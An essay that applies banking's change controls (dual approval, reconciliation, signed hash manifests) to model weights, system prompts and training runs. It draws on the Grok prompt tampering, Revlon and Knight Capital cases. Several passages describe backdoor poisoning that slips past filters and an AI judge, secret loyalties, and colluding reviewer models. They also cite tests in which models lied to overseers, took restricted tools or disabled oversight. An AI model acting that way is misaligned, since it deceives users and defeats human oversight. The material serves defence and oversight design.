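# Applying trading-floor change controls to model weights, prompts and training runs

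## How banks check trades, and what an insider can change in an AI system

Rogue trading occurs when a bank employee takes unauthorized positions and hides them from the bank. The trader commits the bank's money rather than stealing it, so losses can far exceed what a thief could take. Four cases since the 1990s, at Barings, Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS, cost more than a billion dollars each. Banks defend themselves mainly through segregation of duties, arranging work so that nobody can both make a change and record or check it.

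Engineers with the right access at AI companies are in a comparable position. They can alter the files, instructions or training process that a model's behavior depends on, and the model may then treat millions of users differently without any of them noticing. Whether the banks' controls would stop or expose such an engineer depends on what each control catches in a bank and what an engineer can alter in an AI system.

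### The life of a trade

A trading bank divides its work among separate groups of staff. Traders and salespeople in the front office deal with the market. The back office records and confirms trades and moves the money. Many banks also have a middle office, independent of the dealing room, which monitors risk. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual*, a handbook for bank examiners, describes this split in pages dated February 1998. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidelines on exchange traded Interest Rate Futures* ask banks to separate the front and back offices physically as well as organizationally, and give the middle office the job of validating the models that value the bank's positions.

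Suppose a currency trader wants to buy 10 million euros for dollars, with payment in two days. She telephones one or more dealers, usually on a taped line, and asks each for both a buying and a selling price, without revealing which she wants. When she accepts a price, say 1.10 dollars per euro, the deal binds both banks. All this takes seconds. Before accepting a price, she must check that the trade fits within her own limits and the credit line her bank allows the counterparty, the institution on the other side.

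The trader then books the trade. In older arrangements, she writes a ticket by hand and somebody carries it to the back office. In newer ones, she types the details into a system and back-office staff verify them before final acceptance. Either way, the record shows the date and time, the counterparty, the amount, the price and the manner of payment. The time lets a checker compare the price of 1.10 with the market price at that minute. A price well off the market can mean that the trader is passing a profit to a friend at the other bank or pushing a loss into a later month.

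Back-office staff, not the trader, then compare the trade's terms with their counterparts at the other bank. An invented trade should fail this step, called confirmation, because the other bank has no record of it.

Two days later the trade settles: the back office pays out 11 million dollars and checks that 10 million euros have arrived in the bank's account abroad. The Foreign Exchange Committee's *Management of Operational Risk in Foreign Exchange* (2013), a set of sixty recommended practices from an industry group, makes checking that account a separate step. Another practice makes operations staff, not traders, responsible for settlement instructions, which specify where the money goes. A trader who could edit those instructions could send the payment to her own account.

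Meanwhile, the bank calculates the position's value every day. If the euro slips to 1.095 dollars on the first evening, the trade has lost 50,000 dollars. The trader will already have calculated this for herself, but the Federal Reserve does not want her figure in the official profit-and-loss report. Staff outside the trading function prepare that report, using prices from sources she does not control. They also check whether the result makes sense. A trader with permission to make small, well-hedged trades should not be earning large profits, and an unexplained profit deserves as much attention as an unexplained loss.

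Banks keep the trader out of all these later steps so that each one produces a record she did not write. Staff can then reconcile the records, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference, known as a break. If one person writes both records, they will always agree, and the comparison is worthless. Most breaks come from ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped amount or a trade that somebody forgot to enter, and the Federal Reserve cites catching mistakes, as well as preventing fraud, as a reason for separating these steps from trading. Because staff investigate every break as a matter of routine, they don't have to suspect anybody before they look.

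### What the European supervisors ask for

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the European Banking Authority, gathered these practices into its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (October 2010). The first five of the 17 principles cover governance, the next ten internal controls and the last two internal reporting. CEBS expected national supervisors to add them to their own rules by 30 June 2011. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, adopted the principles with slight changes of wording in its *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2018). The full text is also available in Polish as CEBS's *Wytyczne dotyczące zarządzania ryzykiem operacyjnym w działalności związanej z rynkiem* (2010).

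Principle 11 reads, in the MFSA wording, "Confirmation, settlement and reconciliation processes should be appropriately designed and properly executed." This is vague, but the paragraphs beneath it are more specific. CEBS assigns all three processes to control and support functions, meaning everyone who supports, verifies or monitors trades without making them. It asks for confirmations to pass between the control staff of the two banks, and where the paperwork is slow, it suggests that they telephone each other to establish that the trade exists. Staff should reconcile positions and known cash flows daily, both among the bank's own systems and with outside parties. The reconciliation should include amendments and cancellations. A trade between two desks of the same bank has no outside party to confirm it, so CEBS asks staff to match the two sides every day on their main terms.

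CEBS suggests that banks consider keeping front-office staff physically away from back-office computers, printers and documents when back-office staff are out. Complaints and queries from counterparties should go to people independent of the trading desk, because desk staff who manage the relationship may not take a warning seriously enough. Banks should pay control staff for meeting control objectives, whatever the results of the business they oversee. CEBS also considers it good practice for traders to spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from trading (see "Mandatory leave and staff rotation"). It also warns that checking only once a month can leave problems undiscovered for too long.

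In a consultation on managing operational risk, some banks told CEBS that control teams should sit alongside each business because they would understand the products better. CEBS replied in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) that weaknesses in earlier rogue trading cases came partly from fragmented control functions. It did not forbid the arrangement, but it asked banks that use it to make sure there are no gaps between the teams' work. Both sides have a point, and AI developers face the same choice. A checker who sits with the training team understands what she is looking at, but she is also one of several checkers who may each assume that another has looked.

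In the four famous cases the failures fell at different points in the chain:

- At Barings, which collapsed in 1995, segregation of duties failed, because one man ran both the trading and the back office in Singapore.
- At Daiwa's New York branch, where the losses came to light the same year, reconciliation failed, because nobody independent of the trader compared the bank's bond holdings with the custodian's own records.
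- At Société Générale, in 2008, confirmation failed, because staff did not press counterparties about trades that the trader had invented.
- At UBS, in 2011, the review of daily profit and loss failed, because the staff responsible for it accepted the desk's adjustments without challenge.

### What there is to alter in an AI system

An insider at an AI developer can change the model's weights, its system prompt or a training run. These three differ a good deal in who works on them, how often, and what traces a change leaves.

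**Weights** are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a model behaves. When a user types a question, the computer produces an answer by combining the text with these numbers in a long series of multiplications. Researchers and engineers produce the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand. Once the company releases a model, the file normally stays unchanged until the next version replaces it weeks or months later, so a checker can treat any edit to a released file as unusual.

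Staff can detect an edit to a weight file by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash of the approved artifact, the exact file that the company tested and authorized. A mismatch proves that the file is different but doesn't reveal what the edit was meant to do, because no one can read a weight and see its purpose. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret changes, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that cruder edits can be detected in other ways too. Setting a portion of the weights to zero leaves zeros that staff can find, and adding random noise makes the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, jump above the value that the developer recorded for the saved copy.

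Both examples are crude, though, and an insider who wanted different answers on a single subject would have no reason to use either. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. The substitute shows no damage, and its loss may look normal. They propose signing each saved copy and verifying its origin at every stage, so that a substitute would lack a valid history.

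**The system prompt** is the text a model receives before any user's message. It may set a tone, rule out topics or describe the tools the model can use, and it ranges from a few lines to many pages of ordinary prose. Product managers, engineers and policy staff typically write it. A change needs no training and can reach every user within minutes, so prompts change far more often than weights. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps and has used several versions for a single model.

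If staff keep the prompt under version control, as programmers do with code, the system records who made each edit, when, and which words changed. If someone can edit the live configuration directly, the only trace may be an entry in a server log that nobody reads. A hash of the weights detects neither kind of edit, because the weights have not changed. Prompts are easier to police than weights or training runs because anyone can read them. An altered line is easy to spot once somebody looks, as happened with the change to xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025.

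Banerjee and Aarne point out in a footnote, however, that a malicious prompt could contain the password for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only under conditions the attacker chose. A reviewer would see a harmless or slightly odd phrase and could not look up its meaning, which would lie in the weights. A check on prompts and a check on weights would therefore each cover only half of such an attack.

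**A training run** uses data, code and settings to produce new weights, and lasts days to months. Computers repeatedly feed the model batches of text, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. The first and largest phase, pre-training, uses huge collections of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then uses smaller, more selective material to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and adopt a particular manner. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point.

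Far more people work on a training run than on a released model. Some select and filter data, others write the code or choose the settings, and others restart machines when hardware fails. Legitimate changes are frequent, and the weights change with every training update. Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable reference hash to check the weights against. The evidence of what happened during a run is instead in its checkpoints, loss logs, code history and whatever records the developer keeps of its data. An insider can interfere through the data, code, settings or machines, as in the 2024 case of an intern at ByteDance (see "Controlling a training run while it is under way").

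Banerjee and Aarne worry most about tampering with training data, and a small amount can be enough. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, with no sign that the bigger models needed more. They then estimate what an attacker would need against a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), if a filter removed 99.9 percent of the poison. The 250 documents hold about 287,000 tokens, so the attacker would have to plant about 287 million, or 0.00029 percent of the training text. Going from 13 billion weights to 5 trillion is a long extrapolation, but even if the attacker needed a hundred times as much, it would still be only about 0.03 percent of the text.

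Those figures are for an outsider who puts poisoned data on the internet and hopes developers will train on it. An insider's task is easier. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it, and someone with that access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly because they expect poison from the internet, not from colleagues. Reading the data afterwards may not help. In one experiment they describe, called Phantom Transfer, the defenders told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behavior looked like, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

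### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two aims an attacker may have in tampering with a model. Model sabotage degrades the model by making it less intelligent, less able to act by itself, or wasteful of computing power. Model subversion embeds malicious behavior so that the model advances the attacker's interests.

They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because a weaker model scores worse on standard tests. That holds for a model already in service, whose earlier scores are on file. The argument is less convincing for a training run that goes slightly wrong from its first week, because nobody knows for certain how good the finished model should have been.

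The mildest form of subversion is systematic bias, such as a model favoring one government's view of events on every question. Evaluators can find this bias by asking about politics repeatedly, because it shows everywhere. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive during testing and activate only in the setting the attacker chose, such as a particular organization's code. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, a concealed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group, with no trigger needed. A model with a secret loyalty would have to plan, judge its situation and hide its purpose. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models can't do this but that later ones may be able to. They add that an attacker may be able to use the same method to plant a secret loyalty as a simple backdoor, and that the difference lies in how capable the model is.

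Subversion resembles rogue trading more closely than sabotage does. A saboteur wants to cause damage, whereas a rogue trader and a subverter both want the institution to keep running normally while it carries a position its managers do not know about.

Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. The two overlap when a state recruits an employee. Fear of prosecution restrains insiders to some degree, but it is unclear how much it should. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main American computer crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access she legitimately holds.

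They also hold that this whole field, which they call AI integrity, gets less attention than theft. They start from the usual division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companies protect availability without prompting, because an outage costs them revenue at once. Confidentiality, which includes protecting weights from theft, has at least a foundation in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organization RAND that sets out the threats and a framework for defense. No one has mapped the threats to integrity, defined levels of security for it or written concrete guidance. They concede that companies have some incentive to prevent tampering, because a tampered model would hurt their reputation. That incentive is probably weak, since the harm can occur only after somebody discovers the tampering.

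### The controls side by side

Several bank controls have fairly direct counterparts in AI systems. The table uses four more terms. Dual authorization means that an action takes effect only after a second, independent person approves it. A manifest is a signed list of the files in an approved system or dataset, with their hashes. Independent evaluation is testing of a changed model by people who neither made the change nor gain from the model's release. Mandatory leave is a required absence during which the employee has no access and someone else does their work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hash checks on models in service, approval by several people for releases and dataset changes, tests at every checkpoint, and logs of who approved what. Most of the other entries adapt a bank control by analogy, and the confirmation row is the loosest fit.

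| Bank control | Weights | System prompt | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties: traders deal, other staff record and check | Staff who train a model cannot write to the store of released files | The author of a prompt cannot put it into service | Staff who choose data, code or settings cannot edit the run's logs |
| Dual authorization: back-office staff verify a booking before it counts | Several people approve a release | A second person approves each edit | A second person approves changes to data, code and settings |
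| Confirmation: the counterparty's staff compare their own record | No natural counterparty; an outside evaluator who holds the approved hash comes closest | The developer publishes the prompt, and outsiders compare it with what they observe | A data supplier sends a manifest of what it delivered |
| Reconciliation: staff compare two sets of records daily | Staff compare the hash of the running file with that of the approved artifact | Staff compare the running text with the approved text | Staff compare data and code with a manifest; the changing weights have no fixed hash |
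| Independent profit-and-loss review: staff outside the desk value positions and question odd results | Independent evaluation of the released model | Independent evaluation of the model with the new prompt in place | Tests at every checkpoint, and an explanation for any jump in the loss |
| Audit trail: records lead from the trader to the final payment | A log of who approved the release, after which tests, and for what intended behavior | A version history with author, time and wording | Saved data batches, settings and checkpoints, as far as storage allows |
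| Mandatory leave: someone else runs the trader's book | Someone else handles releases | Someone else maintains the prompt | Someone else operates the run or prepares its data |

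## Requiring a second person to approve a change

Dual authorization, which bankers often call the four-eyes principle, requires a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. Reconciliation and mandatory leave can only reveal a change afterwards. Software engineers do something similar in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes into service. Many organizations have such a rule, but how they enforce it and what the second person examines matter more than whether it exists.

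### How the rule works in a bank

In the currency trade described earlier, the bank owes 11 million dollars on the settlement date. A back-office clerk enters the payment's amount, date and recipient account. The payment software saves this as a pending entry, and no money moves yet. A second clerk logs in under her own name and compares the entry with the confirmed terms of the trade. If they match, she releases the payment. If they don't, she returns the entry to her colleague, who has to correct it and submit it again. The software logs both clerks' names and the time each of them acted.

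The Dutch bank ING offers its business customers two versions of second-person approval. They can require a second signature on every user's payments, or they can let one group only enter payments and another group sign them. Separate groups are stricter because the people who enter payments can't sign them. ING also reminds customers that the second person has to check the details before approving, which suggests that some people approve without checking.

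The rule works only if the software prevents people from bypassing it. The software has to reject an approval from the account that made the entry. It also has to cancel an approval if somebody edits the entry afterwards. Otherwise a clerk could get an honest payment approved and then substitute her own account number. Administrators need watching too, since anyone who can create user accounts can create a second one for himself and use it to approve his own entries.

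The approver also needs information that the proposer did not supply. A clerk who sees only her colleague's entry can notice that an account number is missing a digit, but she needs the other bank's confirmation to notice that the payment does not correspond to any trade.

### When there is no time to ask

Waiting for a second person's approval sometimes does harm, as when a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice at three in the morning and only one engineer is awake. Organizations that expect such emergencies usually provide an emergency route, called "breaking the glass" after the glass on a fire alarm. The engineer declares an emergency, gives a reason and receives temporary access. The software immediately alerts several colleagues, records every command and withdraws the access after a set time. The next day, somebody who had no part in the change reads the record and either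 approves the change in the ordinary way or reverses it.

An insider can abuse the emergency route by claiming an emergency or causing one. The best protection is to limit what the route permits. Restoring yesterday's prompt or last month's weights needs no new judgment, because other people have already approved them, and it solves most emergencies with a model in service. A developer could reasonably require a second person to approve new text for millions of users, even at three in the morning. Managers should also count how often each team uses the emergency route, because a team that uses it every week has found a way to work without approval.

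Training runs are harder to fit into this scheme. The closest thing to a safe fallback is to restart from the last checkpoint with the same settings, which doesn't help if those settings caused the problem. Meanwhile, thousands of expensive chips sit idle, so the engineer on duty has a strong reason to make a change and explain it later.

### What an approver can judge in an AI system

**A prompt edit** is the easiest change to review because the approver can understand most of it. Suppose an engineer wants to add a line that stops a customer-service model from promising refunds above 500 dollars. Her colleague sees the old and new texts side by side, with the changes highlighted. He can ask why the line is necessary and test the model on a few dozen questions with the line added. He may still fail to foresee how the line will affect answers on other subjects, and he won't recognize a phrase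 that triggers a backdoor.

The person who signs off **a weights deployment** can read almost nothing in the file itself, so she approves it based on documents showing which training run produced it, which tests staff ran on it and how it scored. She can check that nobody skipped a test and that the scores are plausible, so her approval is about as reliable as the tests. The approval also has to name the file's hash, or somebody could put a different file into service under the same approval (see "Checking that the running system matches the approved one").

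**A change to training settings** is easy to read but hard to judge. The approver might see the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, drop from 0.0003 to 0.0002. She knows that engineers often lower it after the loss jumps, but neither she nor the engineer who proposed the change can tell from the number what the finished model will be like.

Some one-line changes also add far more material than the approver can see in the line itself. Suppose the line adds a dataset of a million examples, of which 250 carry a backdoor. If the approver reads 200 examples at random, she has about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of the 250, and she would still have to recognize the backdoor. For changes like this, a second signature mainly establishes who was responsible.

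### Grok: a change that went around the review

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anybody, and the company removed it. One person, it seems, could edit the live prompt alone, and xAI's users caught the edit before its own staff did.

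At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered Grok's prompt again. Grok began to answer unrelated posts, including one about why business software is hard to replace, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI wrote that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also said it had reversed the change.

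xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to make sure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond when automated systems missed a problem.

Of xAI's measures, only the added checks strengthen the approval itself, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI did not specify them. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders review it, which is valuable because anyone can understand the text, but it leaves open whether the published prompt is the one in use. The monitoring team would catch another change as blatant as this one, but users on X caught this one without such a team. A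 subtler edit, such as one that made Grok slightly kinder to one politician, might have gone unnoticed for months.

Outsiders can't judge the repair because xAI did not explain how the change got past the review. The employee may have used emergency access, an administrator's account or a server that the review software did not cover, and each would need a different fix. xAI also did not name the employee, publish the altered wording or, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, disclose what happened to the staff involved. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what its maker's staff did. When Grok later cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed by Hitler, xAI attributed that to the same unauthorized change, but nobody outside the company could check this without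 the altered wording.

### Revlon: an approval that did not look

Citibank handled the payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020 the bank meant to pass on about 7.8 million dollars in interest to Revlon's lenders. Instead it sent them nearly 900 million dollars, mostly its own money and enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

Three people approved the payment, according to Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling after a trial in New York. A contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval, which the bank called "six-eye" review. For technical reasons, they had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the principal to an account inside the bank. This required filling in three fields on the screen, but they filled in only one, which all three believed was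 enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank anyway.

Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, while others kept about 500 million dollars, and Furman ruled in their favor. An appeals court reversed him on 8 September 2022. One reason, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), was that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, since Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Dickinson Law counts five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars since 2014, so such errors are less unusual than they may seem.

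Nobody at Citibank meant any harm, but the case is relevant to insider threats because a dishonest clerk would look for this kind of field. A search for changes without an approval should have turned up the Grok edit at xAI, but it would have found nothing at Citibank, where all the approvals were in order.

Citibank needed a screen that showed the approver the total about to leave the bank. Closing off unofficial routes would not have helped. Similarly, the approver of a prompt edit could be shown, beside the altered text, how the model's answers to a fixed set of questions change. For new weights, the approver could see how the answers to the same questions differ from the previous release's. Approvers could then check the effect of a change as well as its description.

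### How much a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers' judgments are. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of bad changes and misses 40 percent. If a second reviewer is just as good and judges independently, both will miss only 16 percent of bad changes (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40 percent if they always miss the same ones.

Suppose one reviewer misses 40 percent of bad changes. Two reviewers working independently would together miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer simply copies the first in a fifth of cases, the pair misses 40 percent in those cases and 16 percent in the rest, or 20.8 percent overall (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.16).

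Each reviewer may also read less carefully because she knows somebody else is reading. If that lowered each one's catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, the pair would miss 36 percent even if neither copied the other, compared with 40 percent for one careful reviewer. The pair would do worse than the careful reviewer if each caught less than about 37 percent.

These figures are illustrative, and they probably overstate how well the rule works against an insider. A catch rate of 60 percent would be an average over ordinary mistakes, but an insider knows her colleagues and can write the sort of change they tend to miss. If they share the same training and habits, they will all miss it. The men at Citibank shared a false belief about their software, so the second and third approvals added nothing.

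### What experiments show about pairs

The calculation assumes that the second person is at least trying. Laboratory experiments can test what happens when both people stand to gain from breaking the rule.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants play a bribery game for real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and spend 4 units to give the briber 16. That last choice took 24 units from participants outside the deal or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned corruption. In some sessions one person played the official, and in others two people decided together and either could veto the deal.

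Single officials completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 percent when each official received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. If the two officials had decided independently, each with a 25 percent chance of going along, they would have completed only about 6 percent.

The procedure helps explain why. The officials first chose separately, and if they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute before the honest partner's veto took effect. Schikora concludes from the choices and messages that pairs were better at working out that rewarding large bribes was profitable over ten rounds, and that this crowded out concern for the victims.

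This applies only partly to an AI company. Both officials shared in the gain, whereas an insider would have to recruit her reviewer. The officials also faced no risk of being caught, so the veto was the only obstacle.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round, but lower bribes when the game was repeated. In another bribery game, a two-person rule reduced corruption because bribers were less sure of success, but adding middlemen who knew the lowest bribe an official would take eliminated the reduction.

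*From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) tested finance professionals and students, over 860 people in all. Each "robber" could take any share of the money that 16 other people had received. Students deciding alone took 69 percent on average and professionals 64 percent. After controlling for age, politics and other differences, the study found no reliable gap between professionals and students, or between people deciding alone and in pairs. Adding a second person did not restrain the robbers, though nobody had told that person to check anything.

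Dice games more closely match the position of an approver, who acts second and settles the outcome. In an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi, summarized in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, two players rolled dice in private and reported their numbers one after the other. They won money only if the numbers matched, so the second player could lie to win money for both. Pairs lied far more than people playing alone, and a later replication found the same pattern with a smaller effect. In a face-to-face version, *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that only the second player lied more than when alone, and that lying increased as the partners kept working together.

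An insider who wants an accomplice also has to find one without alerting somebody honest. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, studied this problem with a dice game in which the second player could also cheat the first. Collusion depended heavily on knowing who else was dishonest. Pairs agreed on the highest number in 39 percent of their games when players could see everyone's past reports, but in 12 percent or fewer when they knew only about their current partner.

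Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which 51 percent of detected internal frauds involved more than one person. That figure doesn't measure how many frauds a two-person rule prevented, because the survey couldn't include them. Still, the experiments suggest some simple precautions against collusion. A company can assign reviewers at random instead of letting authors choose them, change the pairings often, and have each reviewer record a decision before discussing the change with its author.

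### What AI developers say they require

Anthropic made one of the broadest public statements in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which called for two-party control over all the systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. When Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a system in which staff need approval from several parties before they can access sensitive resources, including weights. xAI's May 2025 promise covers changes to Grok's prompt.

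Apart from xAI's promise and Anthropic's general call of 2023, these commitments concern access, and their main purpose is to stop theft. Two people may agree to let an engineer into the weight store for four hours to fix a fault, without anyone having to approve the changes she makes there. Banerjee and Aarne group access controls with tamper-proof logs and programs for spotting insider threats, and they consider this kind of protection significantly underdeveloped.

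### When a model writes the change and a model reviews it

All of this assumes that people write and approve the changes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025.

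When an engineer asks a model for a change, reads the result and approves it, the log may list an author and a reviewer even though only one person took part. An insider could use this to push a change through alone. Treating whoever instructed the model as the author, and requiring approval from someone else, closes this gap.

Few teams can read that much code closely, so a company will be tempted to use a second model as the reviewer. Another copy of the same model has identical weights and is likely to overlook the same things. In the earlier calculation, the share of cases in which the second reviewer copies the first could then be close to one. A model from a different developer should overlap less, though both may have trained on much of the same text. A company can measure the overlap by planting known bad changes among the ordinary ones and counting how many get past both models.

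If the model that reviews code shares loyalties with the model that wrote it, that would be worse than sharing its blind spots. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional 2028 scenario in which Chinese operatives poison the training of a coding model widely used by American companies. The model writes subtle flaws into their software for nine months before researchers notice, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. A company that had also used this model to review code would have gained nothing from the reviews.

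Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *AI Control* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve programming problems and assumed that it might be trying to insert backdoors. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated each solution for suspiciousness, and they used a limited supply of reliable human labor on the most suspicious ones. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 did the rating, and the researchers had to take extra steps to keep the copies from colluding. The choice is between a reviewer that may not understand the change and one that may collude with its author. Banks have had a similar argument over whether control staff should sit with the traders.

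Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most American policies on insiders define an insider as a person, so a model with authorized access may fall outside them. They cite laboratory tests in which models lied to their overseers, secretly gained access to restricted tools or tried to disable oversight. They caution that such tests don't establish how models behave in ordinary use, but add that odd behavior has occasionally turned up there too. They recommend testing models adversarially for the particular job and monitoring them continuously.

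A sensible starting point would be to let a model's account propose and comment on changes but never release them. People could then focus on a short list of changes, such as edits to the live prompt, new weights and the settings of a major training run. Changes to the reviewing model's own weights and prompt belong on that list too, because an insider who can edit that prompt could make the model approve whatever she submits next.

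## Checking that the running system matches the approved one

An approval covers one particular file or text. An insider can get a harmless file approved and then run a different one, or change the running system without asking anybody. To catch this, someone has to compare what is running with what colleagues approved. Banks make a similar comparison every day when they reconcile their records.

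### What a bank reconciliation needs

In the currency trade described earlier, the bank's ledger shows the 10 million euros it expects in its account abroad. Suppose the foreign bank's statement shows 9,999,980 euros the next morning. A reconciliation clerk records a break of 20 euros, asks the foreign bank why, learns that it charged a fee, and has the fee entered in the ledger. The records now agree, and she closes the break.

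Because the foreign bank writes the statement, a dishonest employee would need a helper there to make a false entry match. The comparison also has to cover everything on both sides. A clerk who looks up each ledger entry on the statement will notice money that never arrived, but she will miss a payment that somebody left out of the ledger unless she also looks up each statement entry in the ledger.

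Every break needs a named person who must explain it by a set date. Banks often move unexplained items into a holding account, called a suspense account, while they investigate. This does no harm for a day or two, but if nobody is responsible for the account, it becomes an easy place to hide a loss.

### The same check on a deployed model

Suppose a developer runs a model on 400 servers, each with its own copy of the weights. After the final tests, staff compute the hash of every approved file and list the hashes in a manifest, which an authorized person signs. When a server starts, its software checks the signature, hashes the files on its disk, and loads only files whose hashes match the manifest. While the model is in service, a separate program hashes each server's files again and compares the results with the manifest. It logs every mismatch as a break and assigns each break to a named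 engineer. As in a bank, most breaks will have innocent causes, such as a missed update or a failing disk.

SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character hash however large the file is, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. An insider without the private key can rewrite the manifest but can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

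The people who sign manifests shouldn't run the servers, and neither group should control the checking program. Otherwise an engineer could sign her own file or drop a server from the check. The checkers also need a complete list of servers. If they use an old list, they will miss any server that somebody has since set up and connected to customers. They can find these servers in the network's records of which machines receive requests.

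None of this works on the changing weights of a training run (see "Controlling a training run while it is under way").

### Checking every server or only some

At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 1,000-gigabyte weights file takes a little over eight minutes. If each of the 400 servers hashes its own copy, they can all finish in that time, and a daily check would take up less than 1 percent of each server's day. A single machine reading the copies one after another would need more than two days.

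A developer that found this too slow might check 20 randomly chosen servers a day instead. If an insider has altered one of the 400, each day's check has a 5 percent chance of including it. The chance of missing it for 14 days in a row is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 percent, so two weeks of checks would find it only about half the time. The developer would need 45 days of checks for a 90 percent chance of finding it, while checking all 400 would find it at once.

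The developer could also check all the servers in a fixed order over 20 days. But an insider who knew the order could restore the approved file the night before her server was checked and put her own file back afterwards.

Random checks are more likely to catch a widespread change. If ten servers are running an altered file, the first day's 20 checks have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. But an insider who wants to influence a few particular customers can alter just one server and send those customers' requests to it. Since a full check takes each server only eight minutes, there is little reason to check only a sample.

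### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. According to the American securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight wrote new code for its router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

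The new code reused a flag, an on-off marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares each order had already traded, and nobody retested Power Peg after the move.

Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

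On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer counted completed trades and so kept sending orders. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into millions and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

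The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented all this. A program would have made that check in moments by comparing the files on the eight servers. Knight's records would have looked the same if someone had skipped the eighth server on purpose.

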